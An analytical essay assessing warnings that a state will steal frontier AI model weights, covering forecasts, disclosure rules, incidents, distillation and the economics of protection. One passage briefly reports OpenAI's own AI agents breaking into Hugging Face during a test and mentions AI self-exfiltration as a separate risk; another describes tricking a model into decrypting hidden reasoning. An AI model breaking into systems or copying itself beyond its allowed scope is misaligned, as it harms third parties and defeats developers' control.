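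Thefts at other technology companies gave an estimate of about 1.2 percent per company per year. Over the roughly three years the market covers, that is a 13 percent chance of a publicly known theft of a complete model from one of the four companies. Manifold's criterion is broader in some ways, since it covers theft by criminals as well as states, and of any proprietary model instead of only the most advanced ones. Even so, traders in May seem to have thought the risk was a good deal higher than past thefts of source code and keys would imply, or else few of them were trying hard to estimate it accurately.

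Metaculus asks a broader question, whether anyone will steal or leak the weights of a frontier developer's model before 2030. The answer could be "yes" if an employee posted an old model online, even with no state involved. The question had six forecasters in December 2024. Two figures appeared with it, 65 and 57 percent. The first was one visitor's guess at the crowd's forecast and the second was that visitor's own forecast, so neither is the view of Metaculus.

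#### Why disclosure changes the question

Manifold's traders are betting on an announcement. For a theft to count, the company has to discover it before the deadline, believe that the weights were taken, and say so. The chance of all this is

P(announced theft) = P(theft) × P(discovered in time, if there is a theft) × P(announced, if discovered).

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance of a theft over three years, that companies discover half of all thefts in time, and that they announce 60 percent of those they discover. The chance of an announced theft is then 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.09, or 9 percent. Someone could therefore believe that a theft was 30 percent likely and still be right to bet against the market.

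The calculation also works backwards. If half of all thefts are discovered and announced in time, a 41 percent chance of an announcement implies an 82 percent chance of a theft. If only a quarter are, it implies a 164 percent chance, which is impossible. So a trader who believed the 41 percent figure also had to believe that at least 41 percent of thefts become public before the deadline, leaving aside announcements made in error. That is hard to reconcile with the long delays in past espionage cases, or with an outsider's 2023 break-in at OpenAI, which the public learned of only in 2024.

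Requiring disclosure lets everyone agree on the answer, whereas a question about theft itself might stay unresolved for a decade. But a "no" will mean only that none of the four companies announced a theft.

### Five claims in one warning

A warning that China will steal a frontier model and overtake the United States makes five claims, and each can fail even if the ones before it are true:

1. A state tries to get the weights.
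2. It gets into the developer's systems, or finds someone inside who will help.
3. It takes a complete copy.
4. It can run the copy and put it to use.
5. It gains an advantage that lasts.

Someone who gives each claim an 80 percent chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold, should give all five together only a 33 percent chance (0.8^5). People who defend the warning often offer good evidence for the second claim, such as a break-in, and then describe the harm that would follow from the fifth. A break-in makes the later claims somewhat more likely, but it doesn't replace direct evidence for them.

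The warnings also cover different parts of the list. RAND assumes the first claim is true, and its levels concern the second and third. Ladish said that a theft had probably already happened, which covers the first three claims. Khanna assumes the first four and argues for the fifth. Only Dean predicts the whole series, since in his scenario China uses the stolen model to narrow America's lead.

### Attempts and break-ins

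Outsiders see few of the attempts that fail. OpenAI told Reuters that it is one of the most targeted organisations in the world, which is probably true but doesn't reveal who the attackers are or what they want. The strongest evidence that someone has sought a frontier developer's secrets for a state is the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google employee convicted in January 2026. Police had arrested him in March 2024, so anyone who counts only convictions may record a case almost two years after the arrest. His conviction supports the idea that China benefits from AI espionage, but he took documents rather than a copy of a model.

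In a more recent case, still before the courts, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, in October 2026. Prosecutors allege that he hid a recorder in a conference room where executives discussed unpublished research and strategy, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that prosecutors also say a member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI project.

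Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. His lawyers say the government has shown no evidence that he acted for Saudi intelligence and describe him as an over-curious tinkerer, according to *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, Antena 3's Romanian summary of a Financial Times story. Combs (2026) reported on 25 November that he was out of custody, in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

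Even if true, the allegations would not show that a state tried to steal weights. The charge so far is illegal recording. In Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect*, a law-enforcement official said the FBI was considering an economic espionage charge but might not bring one. Such a charge could also be based on a plan to offer the information to the Saudis later, without their having asked for it. OpenAI fired Alfozan and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

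The alleged spying now appears to have lasted longer than first thought, as happened with the larger state intrusions. OpenAI first concluded that the recorder had been in place since about 28 September, two days before staff found it. In late November prosecutors said that Alfozan's laptop held more than 160 hours of recordings and that he had recorded dozens of meetings over three weeks in September.

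The evidence that outsiders can get into AI companies is stronger, though none of it clearly involves a state. The 2023 intruder took details about OpenAI's GPT-4 model. OpenAI said the intruder reached only Slack chat channels that were open to the whole company. The Hacktron researchers got further in July 2026, breaking into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and then into some internal systems. That break-in became public in September, and CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented it as a sign of how vulnerable the leading AI labs are.

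That is a fair conclusion about their code and conversations. According to five people familiar with OpenAI, anyone who could open its main code repository could see technical details of many projects they didn't work on. Dean had similarly predicted that even a fairly amateur attempt might obtain important know-how, and that companies were unlikely to tighten office and employee security enough in 2026 to stop small leaks. But he considered weights much easier to protect, because a thief would need to move far more data. He put the difference at about a million times, although his own figures, 1 kilobyte a month for secrets and 2 terabytes for weights, give a factor of two billion.

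Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic in October 2026 fits the same pattern. Cathedral says it got into Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic gives a milder account of the data, mentioning business contacts and basic user records.

In April 2026 there was also an incident involving Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had not released to the general public. According to a comment by an automated trader on Manifold, Anthropic disclosed that someone had gained unauthorised access to a preview of the model through Mercor, an outside company, and said that the weights had not been stolen. A trading program is an unreliable source for such details. If the comment is accurate, the intruder could use the model but had no copy of it, and would lose access as soon as Anthropic blocked it. Ladish had warned about outside companies in his talk, citing among other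 precedents the F-35 fighter, whose plans China obtained partly by breaking into its less secure suppliers.

### Whether anyone has taken the weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. Around 1 October 2026, Alper wrote that there were few known cases of malicious actors stealing weights, which suggests there had been some. Her story doesn't name any, though, and she may have been thinking of the leaks of Meta and Mistral models, which fall outside this warning.

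In October 2026, hackers broke into Fireworks AI and reached partly built models belonging to the company's customers. This case comes closer to the third claim than the others do, because someone who reaches a model may be able to copy it. But nobody has shown that the hackers worked for a state or that they took a frontier model, so it still falls short of the warning.

| Incident | How well established | Claim it bears on | What happened to the weights |
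|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI accepts that it happened | Getting in | No sign that the intruder reached them |
| Google, arrest in 2024 | Jury verdict in 2026 | A state's interest in AI secrets | The case concerned documents |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026 | Second-hand account of Anthropic's disclosure | Getting in, but only to use the model | Reportedly not stolen |
| Hacktron at OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI accepts that it happened | Getting in | OpenAI says the repository doesn't hold them |
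| OpenAI engineer, October 2026 | Allegation, which he denies | A possible attempt to obtain secrets | OpenAI has no indication that he took any |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Press report | Getting in, and perhaps taking a copy | Hackers reached partly built customer models |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic accepts that it happened but disputes its importance | Getting in | Anthropic says Cathedral didn't reach them |

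Most entries in the last column rely on statements by the company that was breached. Each company has an obvious reason to be reassuring and may later have to correct itself, as Microsoft did in 2024 about its source code, so "no indication" should be treated as provisional. The Hacktron researchers, by contrast, had good reason to publicise the most alarming finding they could honestly claim, and a copy of OpenAI's weights would have been a much bigger story than access to its code.

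In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The attack alarmed people at OpenAI about security, but it doesn't belong in the table because no state was stealing a model from OpenAI. Dean treats an AI copying itself out of its developer's control as a separate risk with separate forecasts. This is sensible, because better protection against Chinese spies might do little to stop it.

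### Whether a thief could use a stolen model and stay ahead

No publicly known theft has tested the last two claims, so the evidence for them is indirect. The fourth seems fairly likely to hold if the thief has a complete copy. Chinese companies already build and run large models, so they presumably have the engineers and computers to run an American one. They might not have enough chips to offer it to hundreds of millions of customers, but a spy service or a research laboratory wouldn't need that many.

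The developer's safeguards would be little help once the weights were stolen. Ladish's group spent a few hundred dollars removing the safety training from Llama 2, an early Meta model with public weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), writing with the House committee on China, puts the cost of doing the same to a far more capable Chinese model at a few thousand dollars.

A lasting advantage is much less certain. In Dean's scenario, Chinese companies are about six months behind American ones before the theft. If he was right, a single stolen model would save them about half a year, and they would start to fall behind again as soon as the victim trained its next model. Khanna's warning that China could erase the lead with one click describes the moment of the theft well but doesn't cover the following year. Dean thinks the advantage could last because the stolen model in his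 scenario speeds up AI research, so a gain in one month produces larger gains in the next. Someone who doubts that models will speed up research that much can accept his first four claims and reject the fifth.

The recent pace of Chinese progress supports the same conclusion. According to the committee, an American developer reported in September 2026 that a new model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Zhipu publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download it. If a rival can match a secret model in five months without copying it, a thief would gain a lead of about five months by stealing it, at least for that ability. The comparison comes from an interested party and covers only one kind of skill, so it may not hold for other skills.

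### Why distillation does not count

Some of that progress may depend on distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month OpenAI made similar accusations in a memo to the House committee on China. US agencies issued their advisory against six Chinese firms on 8 September, and China's foreign ministry rejects the advisory's accusations as unfounded.

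Officials and journalists often describe distillation in words that also fit a break-in. The House report says that Beijing is using "stolen intelligence" to close the gap with America, and eSecurity Planet (2026) calls distillation an attack in its headline, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*, is more careful and puts "attack" in quotation marks. A scorer working from headlines could easily conclude that China had stolen America's leading models and that the warnings had come true.

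That verdict would be wrong, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. A distiller sends questions to the model and collects the answers, as a customer does, but on a huge scale and in breach of the developer's rules. Guards, locks and tighter limits on staff access would not have stopped the campaigns. The accused are also companies, so a scorer would need evidence that the Chinese government was involved before counting their campaigns as acts of a state.

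Counting Chinese distillation campaigns as weight theft would also mean that Dean's prediction for early 2027 had come true before he made it. The campaigns had been going on since late 2024, several months before he published his forecast.

Counting distillation as weight theft would greatly change a forecaster's score. Someone who gave a 90 percent chance of weight theft by the end of 2026 would score a very poor 0.81 if there was none, but an almost perfect 0.01 if distillation counted. On Manifold, one automated trader listed the reports of distillation among its reasons for betting "no", because they didn't meet the market's criterion.

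Distillation supports part of the warning's first claim, that Chinese developers badly want what American models can do. But it also gives them a cheaper and less risky way to get some of it. A government whose companies can learn a lot from a model's answers has less reason to risk a major operation to steal the weights.

But a distiller, unlike a thief who has the weights, needs continued access to the developer's model. In one of the campaigns, the distillers moved about half of their traffic to a new American model within a day of its release. They had to return for each new model, and the developer could block them. If American companies get better at blocking such campaigns, stealing the weights will become more attractive.

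## Deciding how much weight the warnings deserve

The warning that China will steal a frontier model and overtake the United States combines a prediction about spying with a prediction about its effects. People have tended to underestimate spying and overestimate its effects, so a theft is more believable than a lasting advantage from it.

The table matches each claim in the warning to the closest part of the record.

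| Claim | Closest part of the record | Where the match is weak |
|---|---|---|
| A state tries to get the weights | Espionage, especially thefts of code and keys | The thieves mostly wanted a way into other people's data |
| It gets in | Espionage, including OPM and SolarWinds | Developers probably guard weights better than email or chat |
| It takes a complete copy | Espionage, but with only one or two complete thefts | Weights run to terabytes |
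| It can run the copy and use it | Effects, mainly in Ukraine | A stolen model keeps working after the thief is shut out |
| It gains a lasting advantage | Effects, and Lindsay's doubts about using stolen data | Nobody has observed the theft of a frontier model |

Russia's cyber operations in Ukraine are least comparable to model theft when it comes to running and using the stolen copy. Defenders in Ukraine could repair a network and remove the hackers, so Russia had to keep breaking in, but a developer can't repair or recall a model that someone else has copied. Russia's poor results are a better guide to whether a thief's advantage would last, because the developer would keep improving its models, much as Ukraine kept improving its defences.

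### What silence proves

Nobody has publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model. How much this should reassure us depends on how likely we would be to know. Let p be the probability that a theft has occurred, before we consider the silence, and r the chance that such a theft would be public by now. If nobody announces a theft that didn't happen, the updated probability is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

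Suppose p is 0.20 and r is 0.3. Out of 100 possible histories, a theft occurs in 20, and the public knows about it in 6 of those. If no theft is publicly known, 94 histories remain possible, and 14 of them include a secret theft. The probability that a theft has occurred therefore falls from 20 percent to 14/94, or about 15 percent. If r is 0.8, only 4 histories with a secret theft remain, and the probability falls to about 5 percent.

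Silence should barely lower the estimate of someone who was nearly certain a theft had happened. Jeffrey Ladish said in early 2024 that he expected that one already had. If r is 0.3, someone who started at 90 percent would still be at 86 percent.

Past discovery delays give a rough value for r: 11 months for OPM, 15 for SolarWinds, about three years for Salt Typhoon and more than four for Volt Typhoon. Suppose a theft was equally likely at any time in the past three years, and would take as long to discover as one of these four cases picked at random. If it happened less than 11 months ago, it would still be secret. If it happened between 11 and 15 months ago, there is a one in four chance that someone would have found it, and for an older theft the chance is one in two. The average over the three years is

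(11 × 0 + 4 × 0.25 + 21 × 0.5) / 36 = 0.32.

This is probably too high for spying in general, because the four can't include intrusions that nobody found. But a theft of model weights might be discovered sooner because the files are so large.

#### Why a company might keep quiet

Some AI companies report break-ins quickly. Fireworks AI discovered the first of its October 2026 break-ins on 6 October, and by 9 November it had published investigators' findings that financially motivated criminals were responsible (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). But those criminals had taken customers' data, and one customer, Notion, published its own notice. A developer that loses only its own model weights may have no customers to notify.

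OpenAI also chose to announce a distillation campaign that began on 1 July 2026, which it partly attributed to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Accuses Kimi Operator China’s Moonshot AI Of Copying AI Model Reasoning*). The announcement made a competitor look bad, and OpenAI could add that nobody had compromised a database. Admitting that a model had been stolen would be far more embarrassing, especially for a company preparing to sell shares to the public.

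#### What the disclosure laws require

Some model thefts can go unreported even under new laws on reporting AI incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their removal, only if it "results in death or bodily injury", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). If a spy agency quietly copied a model and nobody was hurt, this duty would not apply. Developers also have to report certain catastrophes, including some that cause more than $1 billion in property damage. That damage must come from something the model does, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, so the value of the stolen file would not count.

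New York's law contains the same condition about death or injury and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Lawmakers replaced an earlier text that included theft of weights without requiring an injury, as long as the incident was clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. California lawmakers also limited some kinds of reportable incident to "those that actually result in harm", according to a California Legislature analysis.

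The European Union's rules are broader. The EU AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to track and report serious incidents, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, though companies can choose another, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* lists the removal of model weights among the serious incidents the Code covers. The five-day deadline in the table comes from BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

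| | Must a company report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Deadline | Who gets the report | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Generally no | 15 days after discovery | State officials, with anonymised public totals from 2027 | January 2026 |
| New York | Generally no | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened | State officials, with anonymised totals from 2028 | January 2027 |
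| EU | Yes, under the Code | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | EU and national authorities | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 |

Under all three sets of rules, a company that hasn't noticed a theft has nothing to report. California and New York also exempt the reports from their public-records laws. The European rules make officials more likely to learn of a theft, and the news could then leak, but the rules do not guarantee that the public will hear of it.

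A reasonable range for r is therefore 0.2 to 0.5, with 0.3 as a central value. If the estimated chance of a theft starts at 20 percent, the silence lowers it to between 11 and 17 percent. The 20 percent is only an example, but it is close to the 16 percent chance for five developers over three years at the earlier rate of 1.2 percent per company per year. That rate counts only thefts that became public, so someone who believes that many stay secret should start with a higher figure.

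### Multiplying the claims through

The next calculation estimates the probability that, within five years, the whole warning will come true, with a state as the thief and at least one of five leading developers as the victim. The inputs are illustrative judgements, and each is conditional on the previous claims having come true. A "lasting advantage" means that a year after the theft, the thief still has clearly better AI than it could have had without it.

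| Claim | Low | Middle | High | Combined result when only this input changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state makes a serious attempt | 70% | 85% | 95% | 3.3% to 4.5% |
| It gets in | 50% | 70% | 90% | 2.9% to 5.2% |
| It takes a complete copy | 15% | 40% | 70% | 1.5% to 7.1% |
| It can run the copy and use it | 70% | 85% | 95% | 3.3% to 4.5% |
| It gains a lasting advantage | 5% | 20% | 50% | 1.0% to 10.1% |

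With the middle values, the chance of a complete theft is 24 percent (0.85 × 0.70 × 0.40). I chose these inputs to fit the 25 percent base rate, so the agreement does not confirm that rate. The chance that all five claims come true is about 4 percent. That chance falls to 0.2 percent with every low value and rises to 28 percent with every high value, but it would be odd for all five judgements to be wrong in the same direction.

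The lasting advantage has the largest effect on the result, since changing it alone can multiply the result by ten. Whether the thief gets a complete copy has the second-largest effect. Good evidence about how long a stolen model stays useful would therefore change the result more than another demonstration that someone can get into a developer's chat system.

The 4 percent figure is also wrong for some harms. A government could use a stolen model for a cyberattack within weeks, without gaining a lasting lead over its competitors. An estimate of that risk should start with the 20 percent chance that a state steals a model and can use it, multiplied by the chance that it would then use it for such an attack.

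### Arguments for a lower estimate

Distillation may make theft unnecessary. CNN reported that, according to US agencies, Chinese companies use distillation to save money and bring products to market faster. But it depends on access that the developer can cut off. In the campaign that OpenAI described, operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to decrypt it in another. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in his newsletter, thezvi (*AI #192*), that the flaw has since been fixed. Outsiders also can't distil a model that its developer uses only internally, and that may be the model a state wants most.

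Another argument is that a thief would gain only a few months. Across dozens of tests, the best Chinese models score about as well as American models did six and a half months earlier, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Many of these Chinese models are free to download. This is a strong argument against a permanent advantage, especially because the computation needed to match an old model falls rapidly. But six months could matter a great deal if the stolen model could find flaws in other countries' computer systems before anyone fixed them. The comparison also covers only models that outsiders can test, so the gap could be larger for unreleased ones.

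Running a model takes chips, and China is short of them. 80,000 Hours puts the United States' AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's. But Mint's *Behind the Nvidia affair sits a vast Chinese spying machine* cites a United Nations report that gives the United States 75 percent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 percent, a ratio of five to one. On either figure, China could run a stolen model for its intelligence services. It would have more trouble running thousands of copies to speed up its own AI research, so the shortage mostly reduces the chance that theft would give China a lasting advantage. The shortage also gives China a reason to steal, because a thief doesn't have to use scarce chips to train the model.

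Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that stealing a weapon's design does not transfer the know-how behind it. This applies less to a stolen AI model than to the model that comes after it. A stolen model is already built, and engineers who run similar models could use it without understanding every decision behind it. But a thief could learn little from the weights about how the developer chose its data or fixed failures in training, and so might copy one generation and still struggle to build the next. An intruder who could reach the weights might well have taken documents about those methods too, which weakens the argument somewhat.

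Most of these arguments are about motive or lasting advantage. They say little about whether a determined state could get a complete copy.

### Arguments for a higher estimate

China's security services clearly care about AI. Buckley and Barnes write in *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia scandal* that the Ministry of State Security has made acquiring advanced chips a priority, and that its minister set up a team for this that reports directly to him. Their sources are current and former officials outside China, many of whom have an interest in presenting China as a threat. The reported campaign is for chips rather than models, which may mean the ministry thinks China lacks computing power more than it lacks models.

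The table above already gives an 85 percent chance that a state will make a serious attempt. Increasing this to 100 percent would raise the chance that all five claims come true only from 4.0 to 4.8 percent. The target's value matters more if it leads a state to keep trying after a failure, because repeated attempts would also raise the chance of getting in and taking a complete copy.

AI may make those attempts easier. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says that in September 2025 it detected Chinese state hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, against roughly 30 targets worldwide, and that a limited number of the attempts succeeded. This shows that state hackers use AI, but not that it makes them much more likely to succeed against a well-defended company. Models have improved a lot since then, which helps attackers, though defenders can use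 the same models to find and fix flaws. Attackers probably benefit more while companies still have many old flaws left, which is a reason to raise the estimate a little for the next few years.

Insiders are perhaps the best reason for a higher figure, because the 25 percent estimate counts only hacking. Anthropic's share-offering filing warns that someone could get a job there under a false identity and that outsiders could pressure employees to share information, according to CBS News. These warnings are standard in such filings, but the danger is real because companies have to give somebody access to the weights to run the model.

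The case of the OpenAI engineer accused of recording meetings is weaker evidence than some officials imply. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as saying the case "shows the lengths that people will go to" to challenge American leadership in AI. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and even if the accusation is true, it should raise concern about secrets discussed in meetings more than about model weights.

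On balance, these arguments support putting the chance of theft a little above 25 percent, perhaps at 30, mainly because of the risk from insiders. They don't similarly support raising the estimate for a lasting advantage.

### When to pay for protection

Someone deciding whether to protect a model does not need to believe that a theft is likely. The basic rule is to protect if

probability of theft × loss avoided > cost of protection.

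The loss avoided is the harm a theft would do multiplied by the share of thefts the measure would stop. Dividing the measure's cost by the loss avoided gives the probability of theft at which the measure starts to pay for itself.

A developer with a 1.2 percent chance of losing a model each year has roughly a 6 percent chance over five years. In an illustration with invented amounts, a theft would cost this developer $10 billion. Limiting outgoing data and staff access would cost $40 million and stop one theft in five. Rebuilding its data centres to resist the most capable states would cost $3 billion, including the cost of delays, and stop nine in ten.

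| | Limit data and access | Rebuild the data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $40 million | $3 billion |
| Loss avoided if a theft would otherwise occur | $2 billion | $9 billion |
| Expected benefit at 6 percent | $120 million | $540 million |
| Probability at which it pays | 2 percent | 33 percent |

The developer should limit data and access even though there is a 94 percent chance that nobody would have stolen the model without these limits, but it shouldn't rebuild its data centres on the same evidence. So two people can agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to "take the warning seriously" because they are thinking of different precautions.

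Losses outside the company count too. If a theft would also cost everyone else $50 billion, the expected benefit of rebuilding rises to $3.24 billion (0.06 × 0.9 × $60 billion), slightly more than the cost. The developer still has no commercial reason to pay for rebuilding, so a government might reasonably contribute. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), whose priorities more than 20 experts helped set, recommends public investment in security measures that individual companies can't justify commercially.

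That result depends on what has to happen for the $50 billion loss to occur. If the thief must be able to use the model and also gain a lasting advantage, the middle values above give the loss a 17 percent chance after a theft (0.85 × 0.20). The expected benefit of rebuilding then falls to about $1 billion, which is less than the project costs. Anyone can justify almost any measure by assuming a large enough disaster, so the estimated size of the loss needs as much evidence as its probability.

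If the strongest protection takes five years to build, a company that waits for proof of a theft before starting will have that protection too late. The company can often pay for the first stage, such as designing and testing the hardware, without committing to the whole project. That stage is worth paying for if what the company learns from it could change its decision about the rest.

The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked priorities by both importance and cost-effectiveness. Tamper-resistant hardware for storing weights ranked eighth in importance but wasn't among the six most cost-effective priorities. Sharing information about threats and incidents ranked second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness, which makes it an obvious early step. Standards for testing companies' defences with simulated attacks ranked second in cost-effectiveness, but that ranking calls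 for some caution because several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests and helped design the interviews. Gekker and colleagues disclose this conflict, and independent reviewers checked the paper for bias.

### Whether repeated warnings lose their audience

If a cheap measure is worth taking at a probability of 6 percent, most of the warnings that justify it will be false alarms, and people may stop listening. Research on American tornado warnings offers some evidence on whether they do. About three-quarters of those warnings are false alarms, and forecasters have long worried that this leads people to ignore them.

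The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter, in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), compared tornadoes in areas with different recent false-alarm rates. Where the rate was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between areas), expected deaths were 12 to 29 percent higher and expected injuries 14 to 32 percent higher. They controlled for other influences on casualties but did not observe whether people had ignored the warnings.

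JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019). They surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Most residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Surveys can miss a real effect, because people may not remember or admit that they ignored a warning. Casualties, which the other study measured, are harder to misreport, so false alarms probably weaken people's response to warnings without making them stop listening altogether.

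People may stop heeding cyber warnings sooner than tornado warnings. A tornado warning covers a specific place and usually expires within an hour, and sheltering takes a family very little effort. A warning about weight theft may stay in effect for years, and following it may require a company to slow down its main business. But its audience includes security staff who can examine the evidence themselves, so they needn't judge every new warning by the reputation of the old ones.

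In 2007 the National Weather Service also began warning fewer people unnecessarily by issuing tornado warnings for smaller areas around each storm instead of whole counties. An official worried about theft of model weights could similarly limit a warning by naming the kind of system at risk and saying when the warning will expire or be reviewed.

### A checklist for a new warning

1. Write down who is supposed to do what, and by when.
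2. Check that "theft" means copying the weights.
3. Find which of the five claims the evidence supports.
4. Start from the base rate and ask what new evidence the speaker has that should change it.
5. Ask whether the public would know by now if the event had already happened. For a recent theft, the answer is probably no.
6. Consider what the speaker gains from alarm or reassurance, then check the evidence anyway.
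7. Work out the probability at which the proposed measure would pay for itself, and compare it with your own estimate.
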